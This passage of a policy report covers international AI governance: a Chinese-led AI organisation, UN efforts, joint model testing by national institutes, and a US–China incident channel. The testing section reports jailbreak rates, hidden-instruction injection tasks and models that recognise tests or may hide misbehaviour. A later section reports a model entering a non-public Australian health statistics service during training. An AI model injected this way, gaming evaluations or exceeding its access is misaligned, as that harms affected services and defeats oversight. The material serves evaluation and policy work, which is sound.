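China supports the UN's work on AI but is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries later that year. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

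Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at China's annual AI conference in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) describes partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The difference may depend on whether China is counted. At the conference, China's economic planning agency also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing and security.

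Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were sceptical of the organisation, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. Some saw it more as a public relations exercise than as a source of firm commitments. The experts thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

China also has an interest in this kind of cooperation. American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, and an organisation devoted to open access could help it win support against those controls. The United States seeks support in a similar way, and in June 2026, 34 other countries signed its joint statement on AI opportunity, which favours growth over new rules. Countries can work with both sides, but having two sets of meetings and standards could make it harder to get any test accepted everywhere.

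### What followed the promises

Some funding can be traced to the summits. Britain and its partners announced their £80 million programme for AI in Africa at the Bletchley Park summit. France and several foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, at the Paris summit with an initial $400 million.

The UN has had less success. The Chinese-led resolution called for more financing but did not provide any, and member states asked the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on developing countries' needs. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, but Fudan University notes that nobody has settled how to pay for it. The target is about 0.4% of the nearly $700 billion that, according to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The South Centre's *First Global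 Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on governments' existing promises.

**Computing access.** The resolutions did not loosen any export controls. American loans can help countries buy chips and AI systems, but the United States offers them through an export programme it designed for its own reasons, and could have done so without a summit. In November 2026, participants at a UN summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, but the idea has not yet gone beyond a proposal.

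The summits' effect on rules is clearer. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated the kind of safety plan that companies had promised at the Seoul summit, and a few governments have begun to make parts of these plans compulsory. The summit was not the only cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published plans in 2023, but a public promise with a deadline gave the other companies a reason to write theirs.

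California lawmakers also drew on the *International AI Safety Report* for a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants in their discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide work on tracking incidents. Two rival countries have therefore begun to classify some dangers the same way without negotiating a treaty.

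The UN resolutions and AI summits have produced the fewest results in joint projects on shared problems. In Geneva, the UN launched an online hub listing its agencies' AI tools and projects, because even its own staff had trouble finding them and some agencies were duplicating work. The hub may save time and money, but it only lists existing projects. The weather forecasts and protein predictions described earlier did not depend on any of the resolutions or summit texts.

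### Whether declarations are empty

Critics can argue that signing a text is weak evidence of what a government will do next, because it can sign without changing its plans. The United States endorsed a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI and then restricted investment in China. It also led the resolution on safe AI, but two years later it declined to support the main international report on the subject.

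Support for the same resolution can also hide disagreement about what it means. One government may support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI because it wants tests for dangerous abilities, and another because it wants to censor political speech. They would soon disagree about which systems met that description.

Supporters reply that governments need common terms and evidence before they can negotiate anything more demanding. They usually cite climate diplomacy as a precedent. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. However, shared evidence was not enough to stop global emissions from rising for decades, because cutting them was still expensive.

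The supporters' best evidence is that American and Chinese rules use similar risk categories. But those categories came from the scientists' report, not the declarations. A summit that commissions research or sets companies a deadline is likely to achieve more than one that only issues a statement of principles.

Shared terms also help assurance more than they help the bargain. Countries must agree on what a test should measure before they can agree on the test, so common definitions are a step towards tests they can all trust. But these definitions do very little for countries that lack electricity and engineers.

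Interest in stronger measures is growing. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held the summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

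The Bridgetown proposal is more specific than most earlier declarations. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments that have not yet agreed to negotiate. Experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents caused by open-weight models.

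## Joint model testing by national AI institutes

The first UN resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, called for tests that work across borders. That November, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes to develop such tests, and its members have since published three joint exercises. These exercises are the closest thing so far to a trial of the assurance argument, that states need tests they trust before relying on foreign AI.

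### A network without China

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. Other countries followed, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of the institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members, which first met in San Francisco that November, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has never been a member. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the United States gave the last place to Kenya, the only African member.

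Both original institutes changed their names in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and ministers told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to arrange voluntary tests with companies, examine rival countries' AI for security risks, and resist foreign rules that the US government considered a burden on American companies.

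The British institute continued its joint work and led a cybersecurity exercise that suited its new mission. The American institute helped lead the first exercise but took no part in the third, which was published a few weeks after the institute changed its name. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The renamed American centre continued to test models domestically, including Anthropic's Fable 5, so joint testing declined more than testing overall.

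After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network too dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still had all ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The network now seems to put more effort into agreeing on test methods than into running joint tests.

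### How testers evaluate a model

An evaluation works much like an exam.

1. Testers decide what to measure, such as whether a model refuses to help with fraud.
2. They write a set of prompts or choose a public one, known as a benchmark.
3. They fix the settings, such as how long an answer may be and how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words.
4. The model answers every prompt.
5. Testers mark the answers. A simple program can mark a maths problem, but a question about tax evasion needs judgement, which can come from a person or from a second AI model acting as a judge.
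6. They report the share of answers that passed.

Testers make choices at every step, and two careful teams can choose differently. The joint exercises were designed to find out how much these choices affect the results.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one |
| Tasks | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Handling harmful requests and resisting tricks | Acting for a user without committing fraud or leaking private data |
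| Languages | English, with 14 languages for general knowledge | Ten | Nine |
| Who took part | The United States, Britain and Singapore, with advice from other members | Nine members | Nine members, without the United States |
| Kept the same | Model and questions | Models, settings and AI judge | Models, tasks, simulated tools and AI judges |
| Allowed to differ | Prompts and software | Language and human markers | Language and human markers |

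The second and third exercises also included separate cybersecurity tests. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### One maths test, three scores

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose an open-weight model and public benchmarks, because they wanted to compare their methods more than to learn about the model. All three gave the model the same school maths problems, showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute got a score of 96.4%, and Singapore's got 89.9%.

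The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to differences in how each team's program picked out the final answer from the text and how much room it gave the model to reason. Once the teams had corrected for these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

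The gap between the teams' scores was wider on a reading test, though no team had made a mistake. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so testers can see whether a model invents one. The American team spent time improving its prompts, gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason before answering. It scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, which used basic instructions. The American score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the British one to what it does with little help. A government that saw only one of these scores would need to know how the model had been prompted.

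### The same answers, safe and unsafe

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. Singapore's institute gave both models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. An AI judge marked the answers first, and then people from the participating institutes marked those in the languages they knew.

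The human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. Japan's institute, which ran some of the tests itself, found that jailbreaks of one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so testing that model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

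The results depended on how answers were marked as well as on language. The Japanese team compared the AI judge's verdicts with those of people on the same 400 answers from one model. If two countries each required 85% of answers to be acceptable (a hypothetical threshold), they could reach different conclusions about the same model if one used the AI judge and the other used people.

| Who marked the 400 Japanese answers | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Result with an 85% pass mark |
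|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 41 | 359 (90%) | Pass |
| People | 81 | 319 (80%) | Fail |

The same model, giving exactly the same answers, would be safe enough for one country and too dangerous for the other.

In the exercise, the AI judge and the human markers disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair would have to be in. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker thought it encouraged the test. The Japanese markers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them, so the true disagreement could be larger.

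Human markers also disagreed with one another. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the English and French answers were similar, but only the French marker found them detailed enough to be useful to a criminal. Differences in national law also complicated the marking. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers by Canadian standards, and one prompt about misusing T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described anything illegal because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

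A model can look safe because it is incompetent. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small six-language test of a Llama model, with some prompts about copyright. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The researchers left the copyright results out of their safety figures.

### When the model acts for itself

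*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore again ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, with 156 tasks in each language. The agents used simulated tools, so they could do no real damage.

Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind contained a trap, such as a list of tweets to post in which one included a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user what to do.

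The larger model passed an average of 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%, far below the scores for chat. Not every failure was dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Weak ability can therefore make an agent look unsafe, although it made the Llama model look safe in Yoruba.

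AI judges were less reliable here than in the chat tests. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge's output described an agent starting a harmful task but labelled the result an outright refusal. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries where people speak these languages have the most reason to pay for human markers.

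Korea's institute also checked whether the amount of randomness in a model's answers affected its safety, and found no significant difference. Results like this are useful because they help settle disagreements among testers about which settings matter. But Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, on 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

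### Whether anyone relies on a foreign test

The exercises give the assurance argument some support. A health ministry would be right not to accept a foreign safety score at face value, since even three friendly institutes got different results from the same model. The exercises also show that experts can remove some of the differences within weeks if they share their code.

The network's reports and guidance contain no example of a hospital, disaster agency or other public service that adopted an AI system because of another country's evaluation. One may have done so without reporting it, since such bodies seldom publish all their reasons for choosing a product. But the joint exercises could hardly have helped it choose. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not say which model produced which results, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs. None of the tasks measured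 whether a model could diagnose a patient or issue a flood warning.

A stronger form of reliance is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. The European Union and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, but American officials first had to assess the inspectors of every EU country, which took about five years. The AI network has no such arrangement. To make one work, members would have to agree on a test method, a passing score, and a way to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested.

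The guidance of July 2026 is a step towards the first of these. It advises testers on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable, recording what they did and looking for errors. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that the guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could therefore follow it perfectly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a hospital should use the model. The guidance also leaves out agents and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

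Governments may not want foreign tests for the most sensitive uses of AI, even good ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that parts of Britain's critical infrastructure will need domestic firms to evaluate AI, and that the AI Security Institute should help set the requirements for those firms. If other governments think the same way, agreed methods will still be valuable because they let each country test well for itself, but this is more limited cooperation than the assurance argument requires.

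### Who gets to test

A national institute can test a model at home only if it has access to the model. Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on companies, most of them American, to grant it voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

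Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was becoming more open to international safety work. But the episode came only three months after the June export order cut off British users. A country that planned to approve AI for its hospitals based on its own early tests would have to allow for the possibility of Washington delaying those tests.

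Institutes can test open-weight models without the cooperation of the developer or its government. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking ability of two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and found them about as good as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. To test the newest American models, it needs the cooperation of the companies that made them, and sometimes of the White House. However, it can test the Chinese models only after release, when nobody can recall a dangerous one.

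Members also differ in what they can do with access. Adan and colleagues looked at what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya marked Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, including some on phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises.

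Money does not fully explain the division of work, since Canada, a rich country, has no recorded runs either. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen their roles. But the division left Kenya with no control over the scoring in the third exercise, where AI judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili and Kenya was the member best placed to notice. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a mandate of several years, but apparently no dedicated computing power, so access to the models alone would not let it repeat a test.

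### Secret results and suspicious models

The assurance argument is strongest for dangerous abilities, which are also the hardest to test openly. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members agreed that outsiders should be able to repeat an evaluation. But a full description of a test for biological weapons could teach someone how to make them, and a published list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Developers could also train a model on published questions, which could inflate its scores.

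Canada's institute has proposed a compromise, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Testers would explain the purpose and method of an evaluation as fully as possible but withhold the most sensitive data, such as questions about weapons. A foreign government could then judge whether the testers had worked carefully, but would still have to take the result on trust, much as it does with intelligence from an ally.

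A well-designed test can also fail if the model recognises it as a test. In the third exercise, testers asked an agent to create a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers noticed at least seven such cases in English, two from one model and five from the other. Some of the simulated tools were unrealistic enough to reveal the test, but not every case had such an obvious cause.

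Test results can mislead in either direction when a model detects that it is being tested. An agent that treats the scenario as unreal may agree to a crime it would otherwise refuse, making it look more dangerous than it is. A model that predicts its testers will punish bad behaviour may hide that behaviour and look safer than it is. More realistic tools would help, and the institutes plan to focus particularly on agents in future guidance. Agreement between countries does not solve this problem, because ten institutes that ran the same recognisable test would all get the same misleading result.

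### Whether China should join

Supporters of Chinese membership can argue that people in every member country can download powerful Chinese models, so a harmful flaw in one would also affect people outside China. A Chinese partner might persuade the developer to let foreign testers examine a model before its release, while there was still time to correct it.

China's participation would also improve the tests. The network has evaluated models in Mandarin without an institute from mainland China, just as it tested Telugu and Hindi without one from India. A single set of methods would also benefit countries that buy AI from both China and the United States. Without one, the network and China's World AI Cooperation Organization may each end up with tests that the other's members do not accept.

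Opponents of Chinese participation worry first about security, because joint tests of hacking or biological abilities can reveal expertise that a rival could misuse. Access to models is an even more immediate problem. The White House hesitated to share new American models even with Britain, and it would be far more cautious if Chinese officials sat in the same working group. The network could lose early access to American models without gaining access to Chinese ones.

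The two sides would also disagree about what counts as a safe answer. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese evaluator might fail a model for an accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. It is also unclear who would represent China. Its nearest equivalent to the other institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of research bodies, not a single government testing office.

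These objections are convincing for early access and for tests of dangerous abilities, but they have little force against work like the first exercise, which used a publicly downloadable model and publicly available maths problems. A Chinese institute could repeat that test now, without joining the network, and compare its score with the other three. If the scores differed, its engineers and the network's could look for the cause together, as the first three teams did. Neither side would gain access to the other's secret models, but the work would show whether they could agree on a measurement before anyone asked them to agree on what was safe.

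## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China discuss AI safety mainly through direct talks, because China does not belong to the network of AI institutes. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel through which either can warn the other of a serious AI incident. They have not said publicly what counts as a serious incident.

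### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. The Carnegie Endowment considered this a modest result because the leaders had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

The United States and China sent mismatched delegations to their AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China saw AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse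 of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

Biden and Xi were more specific in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, because neither country had announced any plan to hand that decision to AI, and neither could check whether the other was keeping its word. But it specified one decision and who must make it, which later statements on AI have seldom done.

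Official AI talks then lapsed, and the two countries did not agree to resume them until two years after the Geneva meeting. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026)). Four days later, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)), but gave no date or agenda.

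By July officials were planning talks for September under Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the talks to begin by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

### The September agreement in two versions

Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

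Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit at first seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote at the time in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Late on the 25th, however, the US government announced a dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). China published its own list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

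The table compares the Chinese list with the American wording quoted or described in two news reports, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
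| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreed name |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

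The two versions are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, but China has not adopted it. When Xinhua later reported a conversation between the leaders, it used "super intelligence" for what Trump said and "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said.

In a crisis, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could exploit this difference by arguing that the system involved was not a "superintelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for AI far more capable than humans. A list of the kinds of event each side must report would close this loophole, whatever the two governments called the technology.

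The American proposal limited the channel to national security threats, but neither text does. The governments may have wanted a broader channel, or they may have left its scope to be decided later.

### The speech in New York and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent described the American plans in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

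Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the wider summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

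Trump was rejecting global rules, while Xi was asking for coordination between two countries. An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it needs no global body and leaves each government free to regulate its own companies. The two leaders would be further apart on China's wider aim of giving the United Nations the central role in governing AI.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen differ. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on managing AI safety. But Xinhua's account mentions neither agreement, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the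 Chinese foreign ministry's version. The claim of "minimum guardrails" therefore needs better evidence.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Asked on 8 October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson referred the question to other departments, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. By 17 November neither government had announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards describes a separate session of officials, a shared test method or a working channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

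### What a working channel needs

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the direct line that Washington and Moscow kept during the Cold War for sending written messages in emergencies. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond to one. A direct line is easy to install, but without these, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

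Nuclear accidents offer a closer precedent. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others at once if an accident releases radiation that could endanger people in another country. The state must report when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. Each member also names an office to send and receive warnings.

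An AI channel would need five similar things.

- **A definition of an incident.** Officials must know whether to report only attacks and injuries, or also a model that escapes its test environment and does no damage.
- **A threshold.** If it is too low, trivial reports will bury serious ones, and if it is too high, the channel will stay silent until a crisis has begun.
- **Staff.** Someone with technical knowledge and the authority to act must answer at any hour, in both languages.
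- **A time limit.** The clock also needs a clear start, such as the moment when a company confirms what its model did.
- **An agreed response.** The government that receives a warning should know what to do next, and what to avoid doing until it has the facts.

Staffing matters for a channel between the United States and China because their officials have failed to talk after past incidents even when telephones were available. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in China. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

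### A trial run with the Australian incident

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records of individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

Australia is an American ally, and China was not involved. But suppose the same model had entered a similar service in China, and the channel already existed. Everything in the next table is hypothetical, including the rules.

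| What the channel needs | A possible rule | How it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system enters a computer in the other country without permission | The case counts, even if the model did no damage |
| Threshold | The computer belongs to a government or an essential service | The case passes, because health statistics are a government service |
| Staff | Each country names one office with engineers and translators on duty | OpenAI tells the American office, which tells the Chinese one |
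| Time limit | 24 hours after the company confirms the entry | The United States sends the time, the network addresses and what it knows so far |
| Agreed response | Both sides keep their records and do not retaliate for three days | OpenAI stops the model, and Chinese engineers check whether the intrusion has ended |

The reporting threshold would determine whether China heard about the case at all. Under the original American proposal, the United States would report only incidents that could affect national security. An American official who knew that the model had reached no patient records might reasonably decide that this incident did not need to be reported. But a Chinese official who found an unknown American program inside a government network would not know that the records were untouched, and might fear the start of an attack. The threshold should therefore depend on both how much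 harm an incident did and how it would look to the other side.

The American government would also miss the 24-hour limit if it did not know about the incident. California's 2025 law on frontier models gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and its definition might not have covered a harmless entry into a statistics service. China's rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give most operators one to four hours to report. The United States might need to change what its companies must report to the government before the channel could work.

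Speed also makes a warning easier to believe. Suppose a government studies 100 intrusions by a rival's AI systems, of which 10 were accidents and 90 were deliberate attacks. The rival sends an honest warning after 8 of the 10 accidents. It can also lie by describing an attack as an accident.

| When the warning arrives | Honest warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
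| After the victim has noticed, from a rival that seldom lies | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| After the victim has noticed, from a rival that often lies | 8 | 45 | 15% |
| Before the victim has noticed | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern makes sense because an attacker that has escaped notice gains nothing by announcing itself. A warning is therefore probably sincere if it arrives before the victim discovers the incident, but it could easily be an excuse if it arrives after the victim has complained.

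An honest warning would still reveal to China that an American model can get into a protected network, and perhaps how. It would also embarrass the company, which might prefer to fix the problem quietly. OpenAI disclosed the Australian case, so companies will sometimes accept the embarrassment, but admitting an intrusion to a rival government would be a harder decision. The two governments could make such warnings easier to give by agreeing not to use their contents as grounds for sanctions or a lawsuit.

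### Chip export controls

The chip controls are China's main complaint, and the United States has shown no sign of giving them up. In October 2022, the Commerce Department set performance limits for AI chips and required a licence to sell faster ones to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those.

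Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to Bessent, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy in November 2026. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry.

The department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Before this, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could sometimes use one over the internet.

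*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute did not stop the meeting but was not resolved there. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to the chip controls among the questions the governments still have to answer. If the controls are not open to negotiation, China has less reason to offer major concessions. If they are, American critics will suspect that the administration is trading away a military advantage for promises it cannot check.

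US export controls on chips need not be much of an obstacle to an incident channel, because both countries benefit from warnings whether or not chips are on sale. They would be an obstacle to a more ambitious agreement, such as limits on training, because China would be agreeing to restrain developers whom the United States was already restraining through the controls.

### Accusations of copying

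American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a powerful model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never obtains the original model's weights but can reproduce some of that model's abilities much more cheaply. Many companies legitimately distill their own models.

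OpenAI made this accusation against the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. Both American companies want to protect their products. Outsiders cannot easily test the claims because most of the evidence is in the companies' records.

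The dispute over copying matters for safety because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. It could also damage the incident channel. An American official might want to report large-scale copying as an AI incident, while a Chinese official would probably see the report as a commercial complaint. If the two sides used the channel for such arguments, its staff might take the next warning less seriously. Copying is better discussed in the dialogue, or in the trade talks that Bessent and He already lead.

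### Military use

Bessent gave two versions of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is much narrower, since it would allow an AI system to shoot down a drone on its own, or perhaps to choose targets once an operation had started.

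*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer studies each strike, or that an officer approves a hundred targets in a minute because the software recommends them. Inspectors could not tell the difference by looking at a weapon. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting says Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention a military agreement, so the public evidence for the pledge comes from the American side.

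The two armed forces are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible. A separate military channel is sensible because officers already know how to handle collisions and missile tests, but an AI accident could involve both channels. If a military AI system broke into a civilian power company, an official would have to decide quickly which channel to use, and the two channels might carry different accounts.

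### Divided bureaucracies

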